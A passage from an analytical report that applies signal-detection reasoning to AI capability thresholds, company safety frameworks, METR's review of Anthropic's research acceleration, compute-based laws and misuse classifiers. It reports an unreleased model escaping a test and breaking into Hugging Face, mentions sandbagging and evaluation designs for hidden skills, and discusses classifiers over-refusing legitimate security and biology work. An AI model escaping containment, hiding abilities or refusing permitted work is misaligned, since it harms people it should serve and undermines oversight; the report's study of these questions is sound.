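All the error rates above require a cut-off. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) assessed the frameworks in which 12 companies describe how they will manage catastrophic risks. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, and thresholds often used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" with no measurable condition. Many frameworks thus name tests without specifying the score that would trigger action.

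Jackson and colleagues quote some examples from cybersecurity. Google's framework uses the phrase "sufficient uplift" and Microsoft's uses "meaningful uplift". Meta's describes a model that can reliably complete complex hacking challenges at a professional's level, which specifies a type of test but not how many challenges the model must solve. The start-up Magic has a more precise threshold, which includes a model that makes finding unknown flaws at least ten times cheaper for an expert attacker, though somebody would still have to measure the cost.

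Without a trigger score, nobody can calculate how often the procedure would miss a dangerous model. The company also chooses the cut-off after seeing the result, when it knows which choice would delay a release. If a model scores 47 in the invented test, one person can say that it fell short of 50 and another that it came too close, and the framework doesn't settle the matter.

Companies have fair reasons not to commit to a fixed score. Benchmarks saturate within months, no single score captures a danger, and a fixed number could force a company to act on a test that everyone knows is flawed. Experts who weigh several kinds of evidence may well tell dangerous models from safe ones better than any one score. But they too need a criterion, and a company could state it in advance without relying on one number. For example, it could say which combination of results would lead it to conclude that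 a model had crossed the threshold, and how large a margin it leaves for weak elicitation. Stelling and colleagues argue for such margins because dangerous capabilities could arise unexpectedly.

Their scores measure what companies have written down. A company may be more careful in practice than its framework requires, but outsiders can't check that or rely on it. Frameworks can be just as vague about what companies must do once a model meets a threshold.

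### Is one test per model enough for the theory?

Hit and false-alarm rates normally come from many cases. But a developer evaluates Mythos 5.2 only once, and the model either has the dangerous ability or doesn't, so a 13% miss rate may seem meaningless.

The 13% is the share of 100-question draws on which a model of that ability would score below the line, so it describes the test rather than the particular model. Repeated questions or runs within a single evaluation are enough to estimate it. AISI could tell from one evaluation that GPT-6.2 Astra's success rate on Zero Energy was high, because the evaluation contained 12 runs.

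A developer also uses the same procedure on model after model, so Neyman and Pearson's long-run reasoning applies even though each model takes the test only once. If a developer gave the 100-question test to ten models that could each answer 55% of the question bank, it would have about a 76% chance of missing at least one, which is a reason to set the line lower.

The objection is right that repeating a test can't reveal some errors. Twelve runs on a simulated network don't show how well the simulation represents a real network, and ten evaluations with the same weak prompt can miss ten dangerous models in a row. To measure those errors, testers need cases where they already know the answer.

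Developers could create test cases with known answers for elicitation and sandbagging. One team could teach some models a difficult but harmless skill, train them to hide it, and mix them with models that never learned it. A second team would then run its usual evaluation without knowing which models had the skill. The hit rate would be the share of skilled models it flagged, and the false-alarm rate would be the share of unskilled models it flagged. Evans and colleagues tested radiologists similarly.

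This wouldn't show whether a high score in biology means that a model could help someone make a weapon, because testing that directly would be unethical. The nearest substitute is a trial like Hong and colleagues', with a harmless virus, more participants and current models.

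## What makes a company or a law act on a capability threshold?

In August 2026, OpenAI's tests hadn't settled whether its Astra model had reached the Critical level of cyber ability, but the company scaled up testing of its safeguards anyway. Another developer with the same scores could have waited for a clearer result. What happens then depends on rules that companies and legislatures write beforehand about who decides whether a model has crossed a threshold, how strong the evidence must be, and what the developer must do next. The required strength of evidence is the criterion. The required response affects where the criterion should be set, because most of the burden of a false alarm comes from carrying out that response unnecessarily.

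### Thresholds and red lines

A developer may build and sell a model that crosses a capability threshold if the safeguards are strong enough, whereas a red line applies regardless of safeguards. In September 2025 more than 200 public figures, including Nobel laureates and leading AI researchers, signed the Global Call for AI Red Lines, asking governments to agree on enforceable international prohibitions by the end of 2026. The organisers' examples included putting AI in command of nuclear weapons and building systems that can copy themselves without human control.

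Those two examples need different kinds of evidence. Nuclear command is a use of AI, so inspectors would have to find out whether a government has connected an AI system to its nuclear command. Self-copying is an ability, so detecting it takes the same tests as any other capability threshold, with the same errors. A red line specifies what happens after a crossing, but not how much evidence is needed to establish one. Because the response is a ban, a false alarm does more harm. Under the expected-cost rule, this is a reason to require stronger evidence, unless the harm from a miss also rises by at least as much.

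Anthropic may be moving towards a line of this kind for itself. Yang Liang (2026), writing for the Chinese technology site DoNews about Anthropic's stock-market filing of 2 November, reports that the company has no plan to let Claude design and build its successors without substantial human oversight, even if that becomes possible. This is much weaker than a commitment never to do so. Yang also reports that the company is considering a policy change to keep humans in control.

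### Three companies' rules

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect in July, and Anthropic still listed it as current on 2 December. The table sets it beside OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of September 2025:

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Described abilities in weapons, sabotage and automated research | "High" or "Critical" ability in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity or AI self-improvement | "Critical capability levels" in several fields |
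| Who decides | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | Company leaders, on the advice of an internal safety group | Internal governance bodies |
| Response | Planned safeguards for each threshold, and a public report on the remaining risk | High: safeguards before release. Critical: safeguards during development too | Security measures, and a written case that release is safe |
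| When evidence is unclear | For automated research, expecting a crossing is enough | A preset score on automated tests marks a possible crossing, and experts then look closer | An "alert threshold" is meant to trip before a model reaches the level itself |

OpenAI and Google both screen in two stages, so the first cut-off can be low. In 2025, for example, Gemini 2.5 Pro crossed Google's alert threshold for cyberattacks, but Google judged after a closer look that it hadn't reached the critical level.

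The final decision is much less mechanical. Jackson and colleagues quote OpenAI's cybersecurity definitions, under which a model can be High if it automates whole operations against "reasonably hardened" targets, while the Critical level concerns "hardened" ones. Someone has to judge whether a target is hardened or only reasonably hardened. Anthropic says it can't yet specify which evaluations will show that a model has passed a threshold.

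OpenAI and Anthropic also allow themselves to do less if their rivals do less. OpenAI may relax its requirements if another developer releases an equally dangerous system without comparable safeguards. Anthropic separates its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, and says it can't promise to follow those recommendations alone.

### Acting because danger cannot be ruled out

The 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* let the company release a model with its ordinary safeguards only if it could show that the model's abilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds. In May 2025 Anthropic couldn't show this for Claude Opus 4 's abilities related to biological weapons, so it applied its stronger standard, ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3), without having concluded that the model had crossed the threshold. This criterion for acting was low, but not every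 new model met it. Claude Sonnet 4, a less capable model released the same day, kept the ordinary safeguards.

A false alarm would have done fairly little harm. The new classifiers covered a narrow set of questions about weapons, and the new security controls mostly affected Anthropic's own staff. The company also called the step provisional, so it could have lifted these measures if later tests had cleared the model. A rule requiring a developer to delete the model would have needed much better evidence.

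It is still unclear whether this alarm was a hit. Claude Opus 4 was one of the models in a laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues. Their best estimate was that the models gave novices a modest benefit, but the range around that estimate included no benefit.

Raising the alarm also doesn't guarantee that the safeguards work. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog commentary on the company's document, notes that Anthropic disclosed a gap in its classifiers that it had taken eleven months to notice.

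### Anthropic's threshold for AI research

If AI systems speed up AI research, every other dangerous ability could arrive sooner than the safeguards for it. Anthropic therefore has a threshold for automated research, which it can meet in either of two ways. One is a model that could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The other is "dramatic acceleration", which has two conditions:

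- Anthropic must "observe or expect" AI capabilities to improve at double the rate it would expect without significant help from AI, and double the fastest extended rate it has seen without such help.
- It must be plausible that automation accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to more staff or more computing power, so that the trend seems likely to lead to still faster progress.

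Doubling the rate means fitting two years' progress into one. In Anthropic's example, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, which together make a ninefold increase. A year at double the rate would bring a 9 × 9, or 81-fold, increase.

That takes far more than doubling each researcher's output. If computing power still only triples, algorithms have to become 27 times as efficient to reach 81, which is three normal years of algorithmic progress (3 × 3 × 3) in one. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, adds that researchers also need computing power for experiments. If labour and experiments matter equally, and only labour speeds up, progress grows with the square root of labour, so tripling the rate of progress takes about nine times the labour. She estimates that Anthropic's researchers must now be working about ten times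 as fast as they would without AI, though she calls this very uncertain. The work inside the company has therefore already changed a great deal by the time this alarm goes off.

In May, METR (2026) had already concluded that Anthropic's February risk report didn't adequately support its conclusion about this risk, partly because it relied on a small, loosely worded staff survey. In its next *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up the company's progress by less than a factor of two.

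Anthropic was less certain in the private version. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), its central estimate there was just below two, which it thought was more likely to be too high than too low, though it also found a true figure above two plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one indicator in the private report, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". "Less than two" was accurate, but a reader could take it to mean 1.2.

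In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (5 November 2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that the models had crossed the threshold by then. Most of the researchers involved, at both METR and Anthropic, leaned towards thinking they hadn't.

On the same day, METR published a second, larger study, which estimated how fast Anthropic was improving its models in October. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR takes no payment for such work, although AI companies give it access and free use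 of their models. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, and guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration.

Anthropic was already moving in this direction. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, compares three versions of the prospectus for its stock-market listing:

| Date | What Anthropic told investors |
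|---|---|
| 26 October | It might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards |
| 2 November | It had in the past failed to notice one until afterwards, "may imminently meet" the threshold, and had not designated any current model as exceeding it |
| 10 November | It had met the threshold, because of what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress |

On 9 November, the day before the last of these, Anthropic wrote in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 that it didn't think the model met the threshold, though it was uncertain. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, since one is about a single model and the other is about where the company's research is heading. Zinner found no separate announcement of the decision on Anthropic's website.

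### Was it twice as fast?

METR's main public measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025 this score has grown at 1.9 times its earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Whether that counts as a doubling depends on the criterion:

| Rule | Estimate needed, if the interval stays as wide in proportion | Does 1.9 set off the alarm? |
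|---|---|---|
| Act only if the data establish a doubling | Above about 2.5 | No |
| Act if the best estimate is at least double | 2.0 | No, narrowly |
| Act unless the data rule a doubling out | Above about 1.4 | Yes |

If we read the interval loosely as a range of likely values, there is about a 50% chance that the true figure exceeds two. Under the expected-cost rule, Anthropic should then act if a miss is any worse than a false alarm. It makes little sense to argue over whether the estimate is 1.97 or 2.03 when the uncertainty is this wide.

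Part of that uncertainty comes from choosing what to measure. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that the estimate was about 1.7 before it included Anthropic's latest internal models, which outsiders can't test. Other reasonable analyses gave METR estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. With models from all developers included, the figure was 1.4. METR's two possible explanations for that lower figure are that the index understated Anthropic's earlier progress, or that Anthropic tunes its models less to benchmarks than other companies do.

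Anthropic's rule requires only that automation plausibly explains a substantial part of the doubling. If progress is 1.9 times as fast as before and AI accounts for 80% of the extra 0.9, that share easily qualifies. Under a stricter rule, AI's role would be another source of dispute, because AI alone would have raised the pace to only about 1.7 times the old one.

Cotra concluded from METR's findings and the wording of the policy that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. She works at METR but wasn't part of the project and saw only the public version of the report. She may well be right, but the published data don't prove it. Outsiders can't easily judge the rest of the case, because the public version of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) omits most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic removed that evidence,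 saying that it could help other developers speed up.

### What "or expect" does to the errors

A rule that waits for an observed doubling in the rate of progress will trigger late. Benchmark scores reflect research finished months earlier, and it takes several models to distinguish a new trend from one unusually good release. If it takes six months to confirm that the rate has doubled, the company will by then have made a year's worth of progress at the old pace. If safeguards take a year to build, an alarm that late is almost equivalent to a miss.

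Adding "or expect" lets a forecast trigger the alarm too, which can raise both the hit rate and the false-alarm rate but can't lower either. Suppose, with invented figures, that observation alone catches 60% of real doublings in time and has a false-alarm rate of 5%, while forecasts catch 70% and have a false-alarm rate of 20%. If their errors are independent, a rule that accepts either one catches 88% and has a false-alarm rate of 24%. By the usual formulas, d′ stays at 1.9, as with observation alone, and c falls from 0.7 to −0.2. In this example, adding the clause has the same effect as lowering the cut-off. Better forecasts would also improve discriminability.

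Yet the same clause was in force in August, when Anthropic's private estimate was just under two, and the company didn't invoke it. The clause doesn't specify how likely a doubling must be, or how soon, for the company to "expect" it. Someone could say they expect a doubling if they think it is 60% likely within a year or 95% likely within a month. The clause allows an early alarm, but people inside the company still decide how early to raise it.

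A forecast is also harder to check than a measurement. METR could compare Anthropic's public account of July with the company's data and say that the account understated the acceleration. The November decision is about models that don't exist yet, and METR lists forecasts for future models among the things it couldn't describe. Anthropic hasn't said which models it means, how much acceleration it expects or when. The same rule can lead a company to raise an alarm against its own commercial interest or to explain why no alarm is needed, and the missing details matter more in the second case.

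### What followed from the two alarms

Meeting the research threshold doesn't oblige Anthropic to stop. Its plans include ambitious research on protecting its models from the best-equipped attackers, and an "eyes on everything" system that logs all critical AI development and uses AI to search the logs for suspicious behaviour by staff or AI systems. It also plans systematic tests of Claude's tendencies, and a team that finds more jailbreaks than all its bug bounty participants combined. It recommends that the industry as a whole do more, including making a strong argument that even malicious employees, including the chief executive, couldn't misuse the models to cause a catastrophe.

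One firm obligation may not have taken effect yet. When a risk report covers a "highly capable" model and leaves out important information, Anthropic must give outside reviewers an almost unredacted copy and let them publish their assessment. Anthropic defines a highly capable model as one that crosses the research threshold. In November it said that its overall pace had met the threshold but that Mythos 5.2 probably hadn't, so it is unclear which model, if any, now requires the review.

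Anthropic has also promised to delay development when necessary, but only if it has or will soon have a highly capable model and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. A company in a tight race will rarely have such evidence. Uncertainty about rivals is therefore a reason not to delay, even though uncertainty about the acceleration counts in favour of an alarm.

OpenAI's Critical rating also led to safeguards rather than a permanent stop. Under the 2025 framework, the company had to halt further development of a Critical model until it had specified safeguards that met a Critical standard. OpenAI has nevertheless released both Astra models, and their release depended on a further judgement that the safeguards were good enough.

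That judgement is also a detection problem. The signal is a set of safeguards that attackers could defeat, and a miss is releasing the model with those safeguards. AISI's results on Zero Energy don't show whether the safeguards would hold, because the institute tested with them off. Deciding whether to release the model requires evidence from people trying to get past the safeguards, and Anthropic's eleven-month gap shows that a developer can be wrong about its safeguards for a long time.

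In both cases, the company raised an alarm on uncertain evidence and remained free to keep releasing models. The expected-cost rule and ordinary commercial sense both suggest that the companies would have been less ready to raise the alarm if it had meant stopping. A mild response makes a low criterion easier to accept because false alarms do less harm, but it also reduces the benefit of a hit.

### Training compute as a first screen

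Legislators can't test every model, so they have looked for something easy to measure. They usually choose training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Developers know roughly what this figure will be before training starts, and it is harder to fake than a test score, which a model can lower by answering badly.

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations. California's SB 53, from 2025, covers models above 10^26 and puts its heavier duties on developers with annual revenue of more than $500 million. Both laws impose duties without requiring proof that a model is dangerous. The EU requires developers of models above its threshold to test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. California requires these larger developers to publish a safety framework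 and follow it.

Training compute is a fairly crude detector. It flags harmless large models, such as one that a company trained inefficiently, or one from 2023 that much smaller models now outperform. It misses small models trained on the outputs of larger ones, and models that get much of their ability from using more computation when they answer. It can also miss specialised models, so a US executive order of 2023, since revoked, set a threshold a thousand times lower for models trained mainly on biological sequences than for other models.

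Over time, a fixed compute threshold also misses more of the models it was meant to cover. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, as in Anthropic's example of normal progress, then after two years a developer can match a model trained with 10^25 operations using only about 10^24, well below the European threshold. Faster AI research would shorten that time. Lowering the threshold would cover those models again, along with many harmless ones.

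The European law provides ways to correct some errors in both directions. A developer can argue that its model poses no systemic risk despite passing the threshold, and the European Commission can designate a model that falls below it. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model passing the threshold or of learning that it will. In California, the state's technology department can recommend new definitions, but the legislature would have to adopt them. A developer with a huge computing budget and hardly any revenue does not face California's heavier duties.

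California's SB 53 lets a company choose its own capability thresholds, then makes it liable for not following its own framework. That liability gives the company's promises some force, but it also gives its lawyers a reason to prefer wording such as "meaningful uplift" to a number. Anthropic explains how it meets such legal requirements in compliance documents separate from its better-known voluntary policy.

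### Audits and acceptable risk

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose giving outside auditors access to confidential information so they can check developers' safety claims. They define frontier systems as those whose performance is no more than a year behind the best. A small model that matches a large one would count, whatever its training compute. The drawback of a relative threshold is that, if the leading models improve quickly, a model that could help build a weapon can drop out of the definition in a year without becoming any less dangerous.

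Brundage and colleagues also grade audits on four levels, according to how much they can prove. Auditors at the lowest level rely heavily on what the company tells them, while those at the highest can rule out that the company is deceiving them in any way that matters, which isn't yet feasible. Brundage and colleagues recommend the first level for frontier AI in general and the second, which gives auditors more access, as a near-term goal for the leading companies. A new release or a serious incident can make an audit's findings out of date within days, so they want such events to trigger a fresh review.

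An auditor still needs to know how much risk is too much. In established risk management, as Ziosi and colleagues describe it, an organisation sets its criteria for acceptable risk before it analyses the risks. Aviation regulators expect a catastrophic failure of an aircraft system to happen no more than about once in a billion flight hours. With a figure like that, the threshold for acting can be calculated. Suppose a society will accept a one in 10,000 chance per year that a given model causes a mass-casualty attack, and that a truly dangerous model without extra safeguards has a 1% chance per year of causing one. The developer should then add safeguards once it thinks the model has more than a 1% chance of being dangerous. With these figures, which are invented and open to challenge, "cannot rule out" is about the right standard, and "more likely than not" would be far too lax.

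The 1% is far less certain than an aircraft engineer's figures. Jackson and colleagues suggest estimating risks like this with Bayesian networks, which break a risk into linked variables, each with its own probability. For phishing, these could include how convincing a model's messages are, how much of an attack it can automate and how often defences stop such attacks. New evidence about one variable then updates the estimate of the overall risk. A network shows which guess the conclusion depends on, so people can debate it, but it doesn't make the guess precise.

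### Fixed triggers or judgement?

The reason to fix a trigger in advance, as with a test score, is that a company can't then adjust it to suit a release date. Before February 2026, Anthropic tied each capability level to required safeguards and, according to Williams and Freund in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, had committed to pausing development if it couldn't meet them.

Karnofsky (2026), in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, defends the move away from such commitments, noting that Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise them, particularly if other developers weren't making similar ones. Semafor quotes an Anthropic executive as saying that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic argues that if one careful company stops while the rest carry on, the least careful companies set the pace and the world may end up less safe.

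There is also a technical reason to use judgement: tests saturate, as Anthropic's best task-based tests of research ability had by August. Even the factor of two, which seems precise, depended on the choice of models and baseline.

Competition is a serious objection to requiring a company to stop when it crosses a threshold, but not to setting the threshold. A company that can't stop alone can still commit to announcing that it has crossed a line and to letting outsiders examine the evidence, neither of which gives rivals much advantage. For the research threshold, Anthropic could commit to a full external review as soon as the top of the confidence interval passes two. On METR's data, that condition would already have been met, whether the right number was 1.9 or 2.1. People would still have to judge how to respond, but they would have an outside assessment to work from.

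## Who bears the false alarms and who bears the misses?

The expected-cost rule counts all the harm from an error, whoever suffers it. The people who set thresholds bear only some of that harm, so the threshold that suits them can be far from the best one overall.

| Alarm | Who sets the threshold | Who pays for a false alarm | Who pays for a miss | Who can appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals | The developer, and any business that writes a system prompt | A user with an innocent request | Victims of the misuse | Nobody formally, but the user can reword the request |
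| Misuse classifiers | The developer | A user who gets a weaker answer or none | Victims of the misuse | The user can send feedback, and some professionals can apply for looser limits |
| Permission checks on coding agents | The developer, though users choose whether to rely on them | The user, whose work slows down | The user, and anyone whose data the agent destroys | The user can go back to approving commands by hand |
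| Police referrals | The developer | The reported person, and the police | Victims of the violence | A user can appeal a ban, but can contest a referral only afterwards |
| Capability thresholds | The developer, within legal limits | The developer and its customers | The public | In the EU, a developer can contest the systemic-risk label, but the public has no appeal when a developer decides not to act |

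When a developer decides whether to report a user to the police, mistakes directly harm other people. A wrongly reported user may go to jail, and if an attacker goes unreported, the victims may die. The developer's own losses come later, through lawsuits and bad publicity. With capability thresholds, the developer bears mainly the cost of false alarms, which delay sales and require extra security. The same is true of refusals and misuse classifiers, because a false alarm may lose a customer but a miss costs the developer nothing if nobody traces the harm back to the company.

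The last column is also uneven. A user who gets a refusal usually knows about it and can complain, but the future victim of a miss doesn't know that a classifier is about to let something through, and often isn't a customer.

### Blocked during a break-in

In July 2026 an AI agent broke into Hugging Face, which hosts open-source models and datasets. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how its security team tried to reconstruct the attack from more than 17,000 logged events. The team first sent the logs to leading commercial models, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because the logs were full of real attack commands. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* identifies the models that refused as Claude Opus and Fable. The team then ran GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, on its own servers and finished in hours work that would usually take days.

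*The safety penalty*, published in August by Cisco's security research group, Talos, reports that the attacker was an unreleased OpenAI model that had escaped from a test. OpenAI had switched off the model's safeguards for the test. Hugging Face therefore suffered first from OpenAI's failure to contain a model and then from another company's false alarms, and it had no say in either.

Talos uses "safety penalty" to mean the friction that safeguards meant for the general public create for legitimate security work. It says the change of model delayed Hugging Face's response. Hugging Face reported no delay, though the failed attempts must have taken some time. Talos is more worried about organisations that couldn't set up a replacement so quickly. It gives no figures for how often safeguards block defenders, and advises security teams to start measuring this.

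Hugging Face wrote that the safeguards "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker". If so, d′ for such requests is close to zero and no cut-off would work well. Information about who is asking would help.

People drew different lessons from the case. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*, quotes David Sacks, formerly the Trump administration's AI adviser, as saying there is no reason to limit American models on tasks that Chinese models handle without trouble. Hugging Face said its experience was not an argument against safeguards on hosted models. Sacks has a point about log analysis, because if attackers can get the same help elsewhere, a miss does little extra harm, so the cut-off should be higher. His argument is much weaker for tasks where the best American models are well ahead.

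### Testers, biologists and a developer with a bug

Independent testers had trouble evaluating Claude Fable 5 in June because its classifiers kept intervening. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that about 8% of tasks fell back to Claude Opus 4.8 in tests run by the firm Artificial Analysis, so the published score combines results from two models. On Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks, about 35% of tasks fell back. Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it did alone, and the pass rate was 17.6% where Opus 4.8 took over, but the two sets of tasks may not have been equally hard.

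Another firm, Vals AI, published one set of scores that used the fallback and another that counted every refusal as a failure. Fable 5's overall score was nearly the same in both (75.14% and 74.92%). On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, counting refusals as failures lowered its score from 93% to 56% and its rank from second to 94th. The false alarms were again concentrated in a few subjects.

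The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs tests of abstract reasoning, declined to run its verified evaluations because Anthropic required every user to let it keep prompts and answers for 30 days, and the foundation wanted to keep its questions secret. This burden is separate from false alarms, because monitoring for misuse imposes it on users whether or not they trigger an alarm.

Biologists have waited longest for usable access. Even after loosening the classifier in August, Anthropic said Fable 5 wasn't yet usable for professional biology research or drug development. OpenAI also acknowledges in *Life Science Research Special Access Program* that its standard safeguards can cause "high friction for some researchers".

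Some of the harm from false alarms falls on strangers, as the harm from misses does. Anthropic gives the example of captopril, a blood-pressure drug that scientists developed by isolating toxic components of snake venom. If a classifier slows work like that, future patients lose the most, and they will never know that a better drug could have reached them sooner.

In ./techtipsy's *Fuck your AI safeguards* (2026), a software engineer describes asking Claude Code to look for security problems in his own product. It found one with a simple fix, but then a safeguard stopped the work. He then used GLM-5.3 to confirm the flaw, fix it and check the repair. The false alarm could also have harmed the product's users if he had given up and left the flaw in place.

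### Charging for a blocked request

Under Anthropic's billing rules, users pay for some false alarms. When a classifier blocks a request to a Fable model before any answer appears, the user pays for the request if the classifier was for biology, the development of frontier language models, or distillation (copying a model's abilities by training another model on its answers). Requests blocked at that stage in other categories, including cybersecurity, are free. If the block comes partway through an answer, the user pays for the request and the text produced so far. The user also pays for any fallback answer, at the rates of the weaker model that writes it.

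Anthropic says it charges because it wants to disrupt coordinated attacks on its safeguards and because these three categories had its lowest false-positive rates as of September 2026.

Charging for blocked requests is a modest deterrent. At Fable 5.1's price of $10 per million input tokens, a blocked request of 2,000 tokens costs two cents. At two cents each, the 198,000 queries that red-teamers sent to Anthropic's production classifier would have cost about $4,000, which a serious attacker could afford. The charge matters more to someone who needs millions of answers to copy a model.

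Even when the false-alarm rate is low, most of the people who pay can be innocent. Suppose one biology request in 10,000 is harmful, and the classifier catches all of those but also flags 1% of the safe ones. About 99% of the charges go to innocent users. The sums are small, but the rule makes users pay for the developer's mistakes, and the developer earns a little from them. Anthropic could keep most of the deterrent by charging only after, say, an account's tenth blocked request in a day, since an attacker would pass that number quickly and most innocent users never would.

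### Looser thresholds for vetted users

If a request looks the same whether it comes from a defender or an attacker, a developer can find out who is asking. Anthropic has verification programmes for cybersecurity and the life sciences, in which vetted users get looser safeguards. Under the expected-cost rule, each group gets its own threshold because the base rates differ.

Suppose that one cybersecurity request in 1,000 from the general public is malicious, compared with one in 100,000 from vetted professionals. The classifier's d′ is 3, and a miss is as bad as 1,000 false alarms:

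| Group | Best β | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Misses per million requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General public | 1 | 93% | 6.7% | 67 |
| Vetted professionals | 100 | 49% | 0.12% | 5 |

The classifier misses half of the malicious requests from professionals, but professionals send so few of them that the misses do less damage than a stricter threshold would.

The invented figures don't account for the possibility that an expert could do more harm with a dangerous answer. If a miss were ten times as bad when the user is a professional, the best β for professionals would be 10, which gives a hit rate of 77% and a false-alarm rate of 1.2%. Not every professional is harmless, either. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI* reports that Anthropic blocked scientists whose use of Claude could have supported biological weapons development.

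Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program has had three tiers since October. Individuals can apply for Defense Access, which covers work such as incident response and malware analysis. Only organisations can get Red Team Access, which covers authorised attacks that test a system's security. Specialized Access covers tests of critical systems such as power grids, and Anthropic reviews those applications with the US government. Some activities, such as extortion and the mass destruction of data, remain forbidden in every tier.

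Verifying applicants is also a detection task, in which impostors are the signal. The programme requires applicants to have security controls, such as frequently replacing the keys that give access to the model. These controls presumably help keep the base rate of misuse low, because a criminal who stole a vetted user's key would also get the looser threshold.

Critics object to the delay, the identity checks, the loss of privacy and the exclusion of people who don't qualify:

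- **Delay.** Anthropic aims to decide on Defense Access in two days and on Red Team Access in two weeks, but says the latter currently takes longer. In *I’m Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, a security researcher reports getting approval after a few days. Two days is quick for paperwork but far too slow during a break-in, so a company has to apply before it needs the access.
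- **Identity.** Individuals have to show a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. The engineer at ./techtipsy fears that the documents could leak, and points out that he can buy a knife without an application. But without some check on identity, anybody could claim to be a defender and the base rate would hardly fall.
- **Privacy.** Members normally have to let Anthropic retain their data, so that it can look for misuse. The company's answer, announced in Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, is a system in which business customers keep the data in cloud storage they control and, by default, do any human review themselves. Until that is ready, some organisations can use the models without any retention. This doesn't help the ordinary individual applicant.
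- **Exclusion.** In September, Mythos 5.1, the version of Fable 5.1 with looser safeguards, was available only to a set of US organisations. OpenAI's biology programme is for selected institutions that already have a service agreement with the company. Cisco, by contrast, had early access to restricted models from both developers, according to Cisco's *Shields up*.

Anthropic has responded to the last objection by sharing the results of restricted models without sharing the models. Its *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that the riskiest behaviour occurs when people can steer a model directly. Business customers can therefore have Mythos 5 scan their code and suggest repairs, but they can't ask it to write an attack. The company also set aside $35 million in credits for securing open-source software. For biology, Anthropic says projects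 in its rare-disease grant programme may be eligible for exemptions from the classifiers.

These measures help many defenders, but the developer still judges whether its own decisions were false alarms. Applicants rejected from the cybersecurity programme can reapply after seven days, and Anthropic can withdraw access "in our sole discretion" if it sees activity that breaks its policies. An outside reviewer for disputed cases would be a modest improvement.

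Cisco Talos' *Sorry, I can't help with that* proposes a more radical solution, letting each organisation control its own safeguards. It doesn't oppose guardrails, but argues that security teams should be able to lift specific ones under authorised circumstances. This makes sense for risks to the organisation itself, such as an agent deleting the organisation's files. It works less well if an employee or intruder might use the model against somebody else, because the organisation would then bear the false alarms but not the worst misses.

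### Which way do the incentives push?

A developer's incentives can be put into the cost rule. If it bears a share *a* of the harm from false alarms and a share *b* of the harm from misses, the threshold that minimises its own losses is

β for the developer = β for everyone × (a / b)

In the earlier chatbot example, the best β was 10, with a hit rate of 77% and a false alarm rate of 1.2%. Suppose the developer bears half the harm of a false alarm, through lost customers, but only a hundredth of the harm of a miss. Its own best β is then 500, at which it would flag 0.018% of safe requests but catch only 28% of harmful ones. If instead it bore all the harm of a miss and a tenth of the harm of a false alarm, its best β would be 1, and it would flag 6.7% of safe requests.

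There are good reasons to expect *a* to be larger than *b*. False alarms happen every day, and annoyed customers complain or leave. Misses are rare, the harm may come months later, and the victims are often strangers who can't tell which model the attacker used. Anthropic's behaviour in 2026 partly fits this account. Within three months of launching Fable 5, it had loosened its safeguards in biology and cybersecurity, and it presented the changes in Fable 5.1 as a response to customer feedback on price, data retention and safeguards.

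But better classifiers could explain the same changes, and the launch doesn't fit a profit motive so well, because almost all biology queries were blocked. A profit-seeking company might still have preferred blocking those queries to delaying the model for everyone, including the many customers who never ask about biology.

Governments can quickly make developers bear the consequences of a miss, as the US did in June with the export controls that took Fable 5 offline and led to a stricter cybersecurity classifier. Forlini adds that the administration had also asked OpenAI to restrict the release of GPT-5.6 Sol until the company could give assurances about its safeguards. Testers had found the miss first, so the government could act without waiting for an attack. Publishing the results of such tests is one way to make developers face consequences for misses before anyone is harmed.

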